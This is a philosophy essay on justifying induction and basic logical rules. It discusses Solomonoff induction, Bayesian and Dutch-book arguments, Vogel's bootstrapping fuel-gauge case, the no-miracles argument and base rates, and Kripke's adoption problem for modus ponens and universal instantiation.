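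This method assumes that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and what counts as simple depends on the programming language. A language could have a very short command that means "until midnight tonight". Changing the language alters the priors by at most a fixed factor, which the evidence will eventually outweigh, but that factor can be as large as we like.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concentrates on another assumption, that some computable process generates the events we are trying to predict. It is hard to see how anyone could show this about nature. Solomonoff's defenders might fall back on a claim like Reichenbach's, that their method does about as well as any prediction method a computer could run. But an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 blocks this defence. For any forecasting program, we can construct a sequence in which each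 outcome is one to which the program gave a probability of at most 50 per cent. A computer could generate this sequence by running the program, yet the program will never learn to predict it. So no computer could run a method that learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg shows that a more sophisticated version of Solomonoff's method, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous, fails for a similar reason.

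### Probability as logic

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that probability theory was an extension of logic. We use deduction to work out what follows from premises we are sure of, and probability to work out how plausible a claim is when our information is incomplete. On this view, consistency requires Bayesian updating, so updating needs no support from experience. Costa argues that this dissolves Hume's problem, because we only have to prove that expecting the sun to rise tomorrow is the most consistent attitude given what we know, not that nature is uniform.

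Costa is right that we can be consistent without proving that nature is uniform. But consistency alone can't make Ruth, Simon or the woman who expects no more sunrises after day 10,000 more reasonable than the others, because all three are consistent.

Jaynes held that people with the same information should have the same prior, and that it should be the one that assumes least beyond that information, which he measured by entropy. If we know only which sequences are possible, the prior with the most entropy gives them equal probability. This is Simon's prior. Jaynes could answer that we know far more about the sun than which sequences are possible, but we learned those further facts by induction.

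Howson also regards the rules of probability as rules of consistency, but he thinks Hume's argument survives. In deductive logic, a person can reason validly from premises that logic does not support. Similarly, Howson holds that inductive reasoning is sound relative to a person's priors, but that nothing justifies the priors themselves. He concludes that "Hume was right" that no sound reasoning leads from observation alone to a claim about the future, but adds that this is no reason to think our scientific beliefs are false.

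Sterkenburg describes this as the "establishment view" among Bayesians, and reports that de Canson (2025) has criticised both its history and the idea that such a conditional justification succeeds. Howson's position explains why researchers with similar priors should come to agree, and how much evidence they need. But the same justification is available to a counter-inductivist, who can reason consistently from the prior for the pack of cards and say that his inferences are also sound, given his premises.

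### Whether beliefs have to be probabilities

So far we have taken for granted that reasonable degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. The best-known argument for this is about betting. Suppose a man is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't. He pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. He has spent £1.20 and will collect £1 whatever the weather. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and argue that only people whose beliefs obey the rules of probability are safe from one.

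Norton objects in *The Material Theory of Induction* that all proofs of this kind are circular. The conclusion of a deductive argument can't be stronger than its premises, so the premises must already contain the claim that beliefs have to be probabilities, or something stronger. The betting argument assumed that a man who would pay 60p for each ticket would pay £1.20 for both, and this rule for adding prices is very close to the rule for adding probabilities. Norton makes the same objection to a proof that Jaynes took from the physicist Richard Cox, which starts from general conditions on degrees of plausibility. He argues that these conditions also need support, which starts a regress.

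Stated this generally, Norton's objection would count against every valid proof, including Euclid's, because the premises of a valid proof always contain its conclusion in this sense. But we can still learn from a proof whose premises are more evident than its conclusion. So Norton has to show, case by case, that the assumptions behind probability are no more evident than probability itself. He seems to be right about the ticket prices.

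Norton also gives an example in which he thinks probabilities mislead us. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all. He argued that only one possible world has nothing in it, while infinitely many have something, so if we spread our probabilities roughly evenly over all of them, the probability that there would be nothing is zero. Norton thinks that nobody can learn so much from so little information. On his material theory, the mistake is to use probabilities where no facts justify them.

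Martin and colleagues, who are statisticians, also doubt that probabilities are the right tool. Besides the result that Popper found shattering, they cite an argument that he published with David Miller in 1983. Let H be "the machine always works" and E be "the machine works tomorrow". H is equivalent to "H or E" and "H or not E" together. E implies "H or E", so Popper and Miller took "H or not E" to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. If H starts at 1/4 and E at 1/2, then learning E raises H to 1/2 but lowers "H or not E" from 3/4 to 1/2. They proved that this part always loses probability and concluded that evidence never gives inductive support. But "H or not E" is also true if the machine fails tomorrow, so it becomes less probable when the machine works. The proof therefore leaves open whether success tomorrow is evidence about the day after.

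Martin and colleagues replace probabilities with degrees of possibility, under which a hypothesis that merely fits the evidence gains no positive degree of belief. They need no prior because they design their method to rarely mislead statisticians over many uses, whatever the true success rate. But they apply it within a statistical model, which for sunrises treats each day as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. They set aside whether that model fits reality. If tomorrow's chance of a sunrise is the same as yesterday's, we can learn about it from past sunrises, and the model already includes that assumption.

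## Whether a method can be evidence for itself

If probability theory can't show that the past is a guide to the future, a defender of induction can appeal to its track record. Black and Van Cleve argued that induction has worked so far, so it will probably keep working. Reliabilists accept such arguments as long as induction is in fact reliable. Critics reply that anyone who accepts this reasoning must also accept some obviously bad arguments.

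### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates. The gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no reason to think otherwise. One day she looks at it and reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge matches the tank.

She does the same on many other days, whatever the gauge reads. She then notes that the gauge and the tank have agreed every time and concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank directly.

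A reliabilist seems to have to accept every step. Roxanne's eyes are reliable, so she is justified in believing line 1. The gauge is reliable, so she is justified in believing line 2. Line 3 follows from them, and the last step is an ordinary induction. Vogel called this "bootstrapping" and thought any theory that allows it must be wrong. Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that blaming the induction doesn't help, because if Roxanne knew that the gauge either always matches the tank or never does, she could conclude from a single reading that it is reliable.

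Bayes' rule shows what is wrong. Suppose that Roxanne starts out 50 per cent confident that the gauge works, and that a broken gauge would match the tank one time in five. After ten days she has a notebook with ten agreements in it. But she fills in the "tank" column by copying the "gauge" column, so she was certain to record ten agreements whether or not the gauge worked. Her confidence should therefore be

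(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is where she started. With a dipstick, a match is certain if the gauge works but has only a 20 per cent chance if it is broken, so her confidence rises quickly:

| Matches recorded | Copying the gauge | Using a dipstick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 99% |

A reliabilist can object that I have described Roxanne's evidence too narrowly.

 

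On this view her evidence is the fact that the tank matched the gauge, not just the entry in her notebook. That fact is five times as likely if the gauge works as if it doesn't, and she knows the fact if the gauge is reliable. But then whether her evidence is any good depends on whether the gauge works, and she would make the same entries with the same confidence either way.

### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. In one of his examples, a father tells his son that a table in a shop is red. The boy asks whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father answers that it looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. He has ruled out red lights without checking the lighting. Cohen called this "easy knowledge" and thought it threatens every theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know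 that the source is reliable.

Many theories fit that description. One is evidentialism, on which knowledge depends on having good evidence, unless evidentialists add that we must first know that such evidence can be trusted. Van Cleve pointed out that coherentists don't avoid the problem even if they require us to have justified beliefs about our sources, because Roxanne can still use the same reasoning to come to know both that the tank is full and that the gauge is reliable at the same time. Cohen and Van Cleve made a similar complaint about Sosa's reflective knowledge. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that we know without any argument that our faculties are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to trusting a guru because he says he is trustworthy, which is even easier than checking his claims against each other.

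Boghossian also lets us use modus ponens before we have any reason to think it valid. He requires that the rule fix a meaning, which excludes the fuel gauge, because we can understand the word "full" without trusting a gauge.

To rule out easy knowledge altogether, we would have to say that a source gives us knowledge only if we *first* know that it is reliable. Roxanne would then need a dipstick, and she would also need to know beforehand that her eyes were reliable. That brings back the problem of the criterion. Van Cleve concluded that we must either allow some bootstrapping or be sceptics about everything. He chose to allow bootstrapping, and most philosophers would probably do the same. But Fumerton insists that "You cannot use induction to justify the reliability of induction", and regards attempts to do so as pathetically circular. To answer him, defenders of induction need to explain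 how induction's record differs from Roxanne's notebook.

### Investigations that cannot fail

Titelbaum's explanation of Roxanne's mistake starts from the old idea that if an investigation can't undermine a claim, it can't support it either. He imagines a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to tell true stories of his conquests if he has had any and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The rumour is correct, so the king hears true stories. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that they could justify him in believing the rumour, because the king had arranged to hear such stories whatever the truth was.

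He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- The investigator isn't yet justified in believing the claim.
- She knows that she won't end up justified in denying it.
- She knows that, if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification won't allow such investigations, except in special cases such as those involving memory loss. Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because the way you know that you are conscious could never show you that you aren't, yet nothing seems wrong with it. Titelbaum answers that this case doesn't meet the first condition, because whenever you look into the matter, you are already justified in believing that you are conscious.

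He suspects that non-sceptics who accept his test must give up either externalism or the principle that whatever follows from justified beliefs is itself justified. An internalist may hold that we can always tell when we lack justification. If Roxanne could tell this, then finding at the end that she wasn't justified in trusting the gauge would show her that it was broken, so her investigation could count against the gauge after all.

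Induction does well on this test. When people ate bread expecting it to nourish them, it might have made them ill. If most inductive predictions had failed, the same rule would have led us to conclude that most will go on failing. Evans and Thébault likewise accept rule-circular arguments provided that using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict on it. Inductive arguments don't always meet this condition, although Evans and Thébault claim they do on the grounds that their premises never guarantee their conclusions. Roxanne's argument is inductive, but the way she collected her premises guaranteed a favourable verdict.

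Unfortunately, counter-induction also passes this test, because it too could have produced evidence against itself. If a counter-inductivist's predictions had mostly come true, he would have had to conclude that his future predictions mostly won't. He avoids that conclusion only because his predictions have mostly failed.

The truth-table proof is harder to assess because no observation could change it. But a student who has never studied the table doesn't know how it will turn out. If "if A, then B" had been true in the row where "A" is true and "B" is false, she could have read off a counterexample to modus ponens. Modus morons, which takes us from "B" and "if A, then B" to "A", does have a counterexample, in the row where "A" is false and "B" is true. Its user can therefore see from the table that the rule is invalid, even though he can also use the rule to prove it valid. This difference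 between the two rules counts against modus morons only if we accept that no rule is both valid and invalid.

### Whether the method was already in doubt

Michael Bergmann proposed a different test in 2004. Suppose you doubt your colour vision, or have thought about it and suspended judgement. You then have a reason not to trust any of your beliefs about colours, so you can't use those beliefs to restore your trust in your colour vision. Bergmann calls this kind of circularity malignant. If you had never doubted your colour vision, relying on it to learn about its own reliability could be benign.

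This explains why the truth-table proof is no use to someone who has given up modus ponens, and why we shouldn't expect Black's argument to persuade someone who suspends judgement about induction after reading Hume. But it also means that such arguments can help only people who feel little need of them. The test is also too lenient, since a lifelong counter-inductivist who has never doubted his method passes it, and so does Roxanne, who doesn't know whether her gauge is reliable but doesn't doubt it.

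In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Matthias Steup looks instead at how much a source tells us and how carefully we weigh it. Checking a crystal ball by consulting it is foolish because the ball is plainly unreliable, and trusting a witness merely because he vouches for himself is dogmatic. But if a witness gives long and detailed testimony, we can judge his reliability by examining it critically, since a careless liar is likely to contradict himself. Roxanne might have discovered that her gauge was faulty in the same way if it had jumped from empty to full overnight in a locked garage. Titelbaum rules this out by having her brother drive or refill the car each day, so that no sequence of readings would look odd.

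Steup's suggestion supports our ordinary use of perception and memory, which give us many details that could easily fail to fit together. It gives less support to induction, because a critical examiner needs a standard for judging which records are good, and the counter-inductivist carefully examines his record by his own standard.

### Whether the argument adds support

An argument can also fail because the person giving it needed to trust the conclusion before she could accept the premises. Ebert follows Wright in separating two claims about valid arguments. The first is that whenever you are justified in believing the premises, you are justified in believing the conclusion. The second is that you become justified in believing the conclusion *by* arguing from the premises. The first can be true when the second is false. If the father is justified in thinking that the table is red only because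 he is already entitled to assume the lights are normal, his argument gives him no new reason to think that they are.

Roxanne's argument fails in the same way if she is justified in believing that the tank is full only because she is already justified in trusting the gauge. The record of induction is different because we can restrict it to predictions that somebody later checked by looking. We don't need to trust induction to see that the sun has risen, although we do need memory. The truth-table proof also starts from premises that don't assume modus ponens. In both arguments we rely on the rule only when we draw the conclusion, which Ebert treats as a separate complaint. Critics can insist that this last step also requires us to be already justified in thinking the rule is good. But if every step in every argument needed such a justification, Carroll's Tortoise would be right to keep asking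 for more premises.

So the record of induction can add support, but how much depends on the person's starting point. Ruth, the forecaster who learned from the machine's trials, would trust induction after ten correct predictions and distrust it after ten wrong ones. Simon, who learned nothing from the trials, would learn nothing from induction's record either. The record doesn't just restate Ruth's trust in induction, because it could have destroyed that trust, but she already had to be willing to learn from records.

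For someone who has always used the method and never doubted it, the tests come out as follows:

| Argument | Could the verdict have been unfavourable? | Is the method free from doubt? | Are the premises independent of the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roxanne's for the gauge | No | Yes | No |
| From the record of induction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From the record of counter-induction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
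| Truth-table proof of modus ponens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matching proof of modus morons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests show Fumerton how induction's record differs from Roxanne's notebook, but they don't solve the problem of bad company, because bad rules can pass them too.

### Failing to persuade and failing to support

Roxanne's case is hard to reconcile with the view, held by some philosophers, that the only fault of circular arguments of this kind is that they can't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. Nobody in the story doubts the gauge, yet Roxanne still has no better reason to trust it than she had on the first day. She might persuade a passenger who trusted gauges as readily as she does, without giving him any support for the conclusion.

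A reason can also support a conclusion without persuading a doubter, as Boghossian's non-suasive reasons do. Showing that a sceptic would be unmoved is therefore not enough to establish Fumerton's complaint. Defenders of induction, in turn, can't show that an argument supports its conclusion just by pointing out that it wasn't meant for sceptics.

### The no-miracles argument

Scientists have many independent ways to check their instruments. Evans and Thébault give the example of Galileo, who saw the phases of Venus through his telescope. Anyone who doubted the telescope could test it on other objects in the sky. Scientific realists go further and treat the success of science as a whole as evidence that its theories are roughly true, even about things nobody can see. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1963 that if electrons exist, it isn't surprising that laboratory instruments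 behave as they do, but if they don't, the instruments' behaviour is a "cosmic coincidence". Putnam argued in 1975 that every philosophy except realism makes science's success a "miracle".

Richard Boyd and Stathis Psillos turned this into a defence of scientific method. Scientists rely on accepted theories to build instruments and choose experiments, and they get remarkably good results. Boyd and Psillos think the best explanation is that the theories are roughly true. Since scientists mostly arrived at those theories by inferring the best explanation of their evidence, Boyd and Psillos conclude that this kind of inference tends to lead to the truth.

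Arthur Fine objected in the 1980s that this argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. Critics of realism doubt that such inferences reveal anything about unobservable things, so the argument assumes what they dispute. Fine thought that a defence of scientific method should meet stricter standards than science itself, just as the mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to prove mathematics consistent using only its safest parts.

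Psillos replied that the argument is rule-circular, not premise-circular, and that a person may use a reliable rule without first defending it. The argument could also have failed, since science might have been a failure. But a bad rule can support itself in the same way. Igor Douven has described people who always infer the *worst* explanation. Their theories mostly fail, and the worst explanation of this is that their rule is reliable, so they conclude that it is. Psillos can give the reliabilist's usual answer, that their rule is unreliable and so justifies nothing, but the critic of realism will ask how we know that our rule is any better.

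### Success without truth

In 1981 Larry Laudan attacked the link between success and truth by listing successful theories that scientists later abandoned, such as the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. He also noted that a theory can be right about what exists and still fail, as the atomic theory did in the eighteenth century. In effect, he used induction on the record of science to argue that, since so many successful theories were false, we should expect today's to be false too.

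Psillos answered that many of Laudan's examples came from immature sciences, and that later scientists kept the parts of old theories that had produced their successes. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero 2025) describes a case that is harder to explain this way. In 1900 the physicist Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of particles that bounce off fixed ions. He used this model to explain why, at a given temperature, the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity is about the same for every metal, and his value for the ratio was close to the measured one. According to the quantum theory that replaced his, Drude was badly wrong about both how fast the electrons move and how much heat they absorb, but the two errors nearly cancel. If we correct only one of them, the prediction is far off.

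Realists can still say that Drude was right about something important, that the same electrons carry both heat and current. This helps to explain why the ratio is similar in all metals, and leaves only its size to luck. That is a fair answer to this example, but the no-miracles argument depends on such luck being rare, and we can't judge from one example how rare it is.

### The base-rate objection

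Howson pointed out in 2000 that, even if false theories seldom succeed, successful theories may be mostly false. Suppose that scientists consider 1,000 theories and 1 per cent of them are true. All 10 true theories succeed. Of the 990 false ones, 5 per cent succeed, which is about 50. So there are about 60 successful theories, and only 10 of them, or 17 per cent, are true. The result depends heavily on how many theories were true to begin with:

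| Candidate theories that are true | Successful theories that are true |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

The same effect occurs in tests for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false alarms. Ignoring it is called the base-rate fallacy, and Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, concluded that the argument had no realistic hope of recovery. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) replies that we commit this fallacy only when we know the base rate and ignore it, and nobody knows what proportion of theories are true. Realists may therefore not be committing a fallacy, but they still can't establish their conclusion, because without the proportion we can't tell which row of the table applies.

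Psillos compared scientists to a witness who knows that most taxis in town are green, and so reports a blue one only when she is sure. He argued that scientists are similarly cautious because they know that most theories are false, so we should trust them when they accept one. Dyck (2023) replies in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* that caution may not be enough. If one theory in 1,000 is true and only 1 per cent of false theories succeed, a successful theory has only a 9 per cent chance of being true.

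Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann gave a better reply in 2018, based on the success rate of a whole field. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 theories tested in a field succeeded. If at most 5 per cent of false theories succeed, at most 50 of the 200 successful theories are false, so at least 150 are true. In general, if true theories always succeed, a successful theory is more likely true than not whenever the field's success rate is more than twice the success rate of false theories.

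This shows that a good enough record can overcome Howson's objection, but such a record is hard to get. Dyck notes that we need to count every theory scientists tested, including forgotten failures, whereas the theories we call our best are mostly ones we selected because they succeeded. Scientists also discard hopeless ideas before testing them, so the false theories that remain may succeed more than 5 per cent of the time.

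Florian Boge objected that one theory's success is little evidence of another's. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, he asked, why should we expect an unknown one to do well too? Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, argues that this doesn't undermine Dawid and Hartmann's reasoning. Still, inferring a new theory's prospects from the success of past theories is induction, so their argument can defend realism only to people who already accept induction.

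The 5 per cent figure raises a further difficulty, because to find out how often false theories succeed, we would have to know which successful theories are false. Laudan offers examples such as phlogiston theory, but we count that theory as false because we accept modern chemistry, whose truth is part of what the realist set out to establish.

Dyck considers dropping the probabilities and presenting the argument simply as an inference to the best explanation. Realists would then need no base rate, but they would face Fine's objection again, since only people who already trust such inferences would accept the argument. Dyck thinks realists would also find it harder to answer Laudan. Neither version helps against the hypothesis that the laws of nature will change at midnight tonight, which would explain science's past successes equally well.

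## Whether basic logic can be revised or chosen

Quine thought that scientists could in principle give up a law of logic, just as chemists gave up phlogiston, which they once had good reasons to believe in. If he was right, modus ponens needs no special justification, because it shares whatever support science as a whole has. He came to this view after rejecting the older view that people choose their logic.

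### Quine against convention

In the 1930s Carnap held that we may choose any logical laws we please, as we might choose a language, and then see which choice is most useful to science. This would explain why we don't need to look outside to know that if it is raining, it is raining. On his view, we have decided to count that sentence as true whatever we observe.

In 1936, Quine raised the objection that Boghossian later adapted against expressivism. Conventions about logic have to be general, such as "every sentence of the form 'if p, then p' is true", and deriving the sentence about rain from them requires logic. In a passage that Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) reproduce, Quine concluded that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

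Quine considered the reply that people might follow conventions in their behaviour before anyone puts them into words. He thought this was possible, but argued that nobody could then tell following a convention from holding a very firm belief, so calling logic conventional would explain nothing.

### Logic as part of science

In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that we test our beliefs together, not one by one. Suppose an ornithologist believes that all swans are white and then sees a black one. She can give up the generalisation or decide that she is hallucinating. Quine thought she could also, in principle, reject the rule by which she inferred that this swan would be white. He held that "no statement is immune to revision", and noted that some people had proposed dropping the law of excluded middle (either p or not p) to simplify quantum mechanics. He saw no difference in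 principle between that change and the shift from Ptolemy's astronomy to Kepler's.

Putnam made a detailed proposal of this kind in the 1960s. By the distributive law, "P, and either Q or R" implies "either P and Q, or P and R". Putnam thought some puzzles of quantum mechanics would disappear if physicists stopped relying on this law. They could then say that a particle has a certain momentum and is either here or there, without having to say that it has that momentum and is here, or has that momentum and is there. He later withdrew the proposal.

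Philosophers now call the general view anti-exceptionalism about logic. Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, defends a version on which logic differs from the other sciences only as much as they differ from one another. Unlike Quine, he gives sensory experience no special status and counts anything we know as evidence. He thinks we should choose the logic that most simply and powerfully organises what we know. One of his examples is the inference from "every F is G" to "some F is G", which Aristotle and the medieval logicians accepted. Modern logicians reject it, because they count "every unicorn has a horn" as true even though there are no unicorns. Ordinary judgements about this inference conflict, and it took a systematic theory to settle the matter.

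Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the “Adoption Problem” and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, doubt that success in science could justify a rule of logic. We use valid rules to reason about how things would be if the laws of physics were different, and it is unclear why a good record in the actual world should make us trust the rules in those cases. Huber's inductive defence of deduction faced the same problem, because evidence that something never happens does not show that it could not happen. Williamson is better placed than Quine to answer this objection, because he counts what we know about possibilities as evidence, as well as what we have observed.

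### Testing a logic by using one

Boghossian and Wright raise another objection, about how anyone would compare one package of theory and logic with another. Suppose scientists deduce a prediction from a theory, observe the opposite, and consider blaming one of the logical rules they used. They must first be sure that the theory leads to the false prediction when they reason by that rule, and working this out also takes reasoning. If that reasoning depends on the suspect rule, they must trust the rule to have any reason to distrust it.

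Schechter suggested to Boghossian and Wright that using a logical rule to conclude that the same rule is unsound is no worse than hearing a witness say, "I am unreliable." If the witness is reliable, his statement is true, so he is unreliable. He is therefore unreliable either way, and we can conclude this without trusting him. Boghossian and Wright answer that the scientists' case is different because their theory and observations are also under suspicion, and if the rule is sound, the fault must lie with one of those.

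That is correct, but a scientist may be surer of her theory and observations than of the rule. She can then assume, only for the sake of argument, that the rule is sound, infer that something she is sure of would be false, and conclude that the rule isn't sound. Putnam could have reasoned this way about the distributive law. However, to work out what the rule's soundness would imply in this case, she has to apply a general conditional claim, which requires universal instantiation and modus ponens. So she can't use this method to reject those two rules. Boghossian and Wright allow that experience might lead us to adjust them, but not to abandon them.

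In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) defend a view inspired by Quine. They accept that we can't always revise one belief while relying on others, the way Neurath's sailors replace one plank of their ship while standing on the rest. They suggest checking whether people who reason by the old rule and people who reason by the new one would both conclude that the new one is better. If so, the verdict doesn't depend on which of the two rules we use to reach it. This is a sensible test, but a rule that passes it could still be bad, since both groups might share some other mistake.

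### Kripke's raven

Kripke argued in lectures in 1974 that Quine's objection to Carnap also counted against Quine. The lectures circulated for decades before *Mind* published one as "The Question of Logic" (2024). Romina Birman, who earlier published as Romina Padró, named the difficulty the adoption problem in her 2015 dissertation and developed it further.

Kripke imagined a man who doesn't see that a universal statement implies its instances, but who will accept whatever we tell him about logic. We tell him that all ravens are black and that there is a raven in a closed box. When we ask whether it is black, he doesn't know. So we tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes us. We point out that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is one of its instances, and he agrees. But he still can't say whether the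 raven is black.

He is stuck because he has to apply the rule to the case in front of him:

1. Every universal statement implies each of its instances.
2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
3. So "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

To reach line 3, he has to infer an instance from a universal statement, which is what he can't do. If he could, he wouldn't have needed our help. To adopt a rule, in this sense, is to start reasoning by it because one has accepted it. Birman concludes that nobody can adopt certain basic rules, because people who already reason by them don't need to and people who don't reason by them can't. Modus ponens seems to be another such rule. It states that if we have "p" and "if p, then q", we may infer "q". This is a conditional statement, and a person applies a conditional statement by using modus ponens.

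Carroll's Tortoise refuses to draw the conclusion, whereas Kripke's man is willing but unable. Kripke's problem, known as the adoption problem, also differs from the question of which logic we should use to evaluate rival logics. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, explain that the adoption problem would remain even if we had answered that question. Even if a completely trustworthy teacher told the man which logic is correct, he would still have to start reasoning by it.

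Kripke concluded that Quine was wrong to treat a logical law as one more hypothesis. Adding the hypothesis that universal statements imply their instances doesn't help us work out what "all ravens are black" predicts. In a passage that Devitt and Roberts quote, Kripke says of this hypothesis that "its scientific fertility is zero".

The adoption problem doesn't affect every rule. Suppose a woman has never inferred "something is white" from "this paper is white", and we tell her that if a particular thing has a feature, then something has that feature. Cohnitz and Nicolai point out that she can apply this to the paper, as long as she can already handle general and conditional statements. They also note that logicians who want to change our logic mostly propose dropping or limiting a rule, as Putnam did, rather than adding one that nobody uses. *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show* (Fiore,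 2022) likewise argues that less follows about revising logic than Kripke thought.

### Four claims that can't all be true

Fairbank and Hlobil turn the problem into four claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. People adopt a rule rationally only if they couldn't reason by it before, and can now because they have accepted it.
2. Accepting a rule can have this effect only if they use it as a premise to infer what it says about a case, and then draw the conclusion it permits.
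3. With some basic rules, inferring what the rule says about a case requires reasoning by that same rule.
4. People can rationally adopt any rule.

Universal instantiation is the rule that lets us infer an instance from a generalization. Suppose that it is a basic rule and that someone who can't yet reason by it can adopt it, which means coming to reason by it through accepting it. To apply the rule, she must infer from it to a particular case. Because the rule is basic, she needs universal instantiation to make that inference, so she must already have an ability that she lacks. Philosophers who disagree about this adoption problem mostly disagree about which of these claims to reject.

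### Reasoning as a skill

Devitt and Roberts reject line 1, because they think accepting a rule is only the start of learning to use it. They compare inference to the Fosbury Flop, the technique of going over a high-jump bar backwards. A jumper can read about how to approach the bar and when to arch her back, but she has to practise before she can do it without thinking. Birman requires that the learner reason in the new way solely because he accepts the rule, which excludes training. Devitt and Roberts reply that by this standard nobody could learn any skill from instructions.

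Devitt and Roberts consider whether Kripke's man could train himself by following the instruction "infer an instance from a universal statement you believe". But he would also have to know when to follow it, since not every such inference is relevant to what he is doing. Adding "whenever you want to know about a particular thing" gives him another general rule to apply to cases, which is what he is trying to learn. So Devitt and Roberts give up this proposal. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, they think he needs a coach to tell him when to infer what until he can manage alone.

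This would surely work, since something like it happens to children. But the coach could get the same result with a learner who had never heard the rule stated. Kripke and Birman can accept that people's reasoning can change, as long as they deny that people can change it by accepting a rule. A coach could also drill the man in modus morons, so the training gives him no reason to think he is learning a good rule.

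Williamson similarly holds that accepting a logic, like accepting a scientific theory, is largely a matter of acquiring dispositions. These dispositions can have exceptions, and we can correct them. A child might learn that any number divided by itself is 1, and that 0 divided by any number is 0. When he concludes that 0 divided by 0 is both 1 and 0, he stops applying either rule to that case. Williamson adds that people can make their dispositions worse while thinking they are correcting them.

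Williamson thinks that people can take up a rule by imitation, without deducing anything from a statement of it. Some logicians restrict universal instantiation because they don't want to infer "Satan is identical with himself" from "everything is identical with itself". One who tires of the resulting complications can go back to reasoning as she did before. People can also test a rival way of reasoning in a limited context, so he doesn't think they have to switch blindly.

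Quine later thought that people who change their logic are only changing the subject. On this view, someone who denies that "p or not p" is always true means something different by "or" or "not", and doesn't disagree with the rest of us. Williamson replies that such logicians accuse everyone else of making mistakes, which would be odd if they were only using words in a new way. He thinks words get their meanings largely from a shared language, so people can disagree about logic while meaning the same thing by "not".

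### Whether a rule can guide us directly

Another way out is to reject line 2. A tennis player who plans to run to the net after her first serve but stay back after her second can follow that plan during a match without stopping to deduce what it requires. Boghossian and Wright think a rule of inference can guide us in the same direct way. They add that if we always had to make an inference from a rule before using it, we would never finish, like Achilles in Lewis Carroll's dialogue.

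This removes Kripke's argument, but they think that a different problem remains. Suppose the man understands "all" in a way that doesn't include inferring instances. The rule we teach him says that *all* universal statements imply their instances. He will understand this "all" in his old way, so he can't learn a new way of using it from the rule. If his understanding of "all" already commits him to inferring instances, he is noticing what he already meant rather than choosing anything, like someone who realises for the first time that if a village is downstream of a mill, and the mill is downstream of a bridge, then the village is downstream of the bridge.

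Boghossian and Wright conclude that the success of science can't be our only reason for accepting such rules. If the rule is part of what the man means by "all", he has a reason that doesn't depend on science. If it isn't, he can't start using the rule and so can't find out how well it works. Part of this argument assumes that understanding a word can justify an inference, which Williamson rejects. The argument also assumes that the man has only the statement of the rule to go on, but a coach or someone to imitate would give him more.

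### Whether applying a rule takes logic

Several philosophers reject line 3. Besson thinks the man needs only to put the right words into the pattern, and her point against Boghossian, that recognising a pattern is not inferring, applies here too. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that he needs only modus ponens and the ability to substitute particular sentences into a general form, which they think anyone who speaks a language has. Chudnoff, in *Reasoned Change in Logic*, distinguishes the principles that govern our inferences from similar-looking laws that govern how our minds work. Even if a mind must be built to apply general information to cases, it doesn't follow that it must reason by universal instantiation.

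These replies make it plausible that no actual speaker is in the man's position. Whether putting words into a pattern counts as logic seems partly a matter of definition, but either way people need that ability before they can adopt any rule. Cohnitz and Nicolai accept this and say it does not undermine Quine's view, because he never claimed that people could start from nothing.

Suki Finn rejects line 4 instead. In her view, a rule must have the form of a general conditional before it can guide our reasoning, so nobody can adopt universal instantiation or modus ponens, but people can adopt any other rule. Péter Susanszky has argued that nobody can adopt the rule for inferring "A and B" from "A" and "B" separately either. Finn agrees with Boghossian and Wright on the most basic cases, but her position doesn't rule out most proposals for changing logic.

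### Adoption as learning

*Adopting an Inference Rule* (Nava 2025, forthcoming in *Mind*) gives the most detailed account of how people might adopt even basic rules. It describes a chess beginner, Irene, who can state how a knight moves. At first she has to remind herself of the rule and work out that it allows her knight to go from b3 to c5. After enough practice she just sees where the knight can go. Nava thinks that Irene reasons *from* the rule while she is learning, and *by* it only afterwards. So a person who infers from a statement of a rule while learning it doesn't have to do so forever, and there is no regress.

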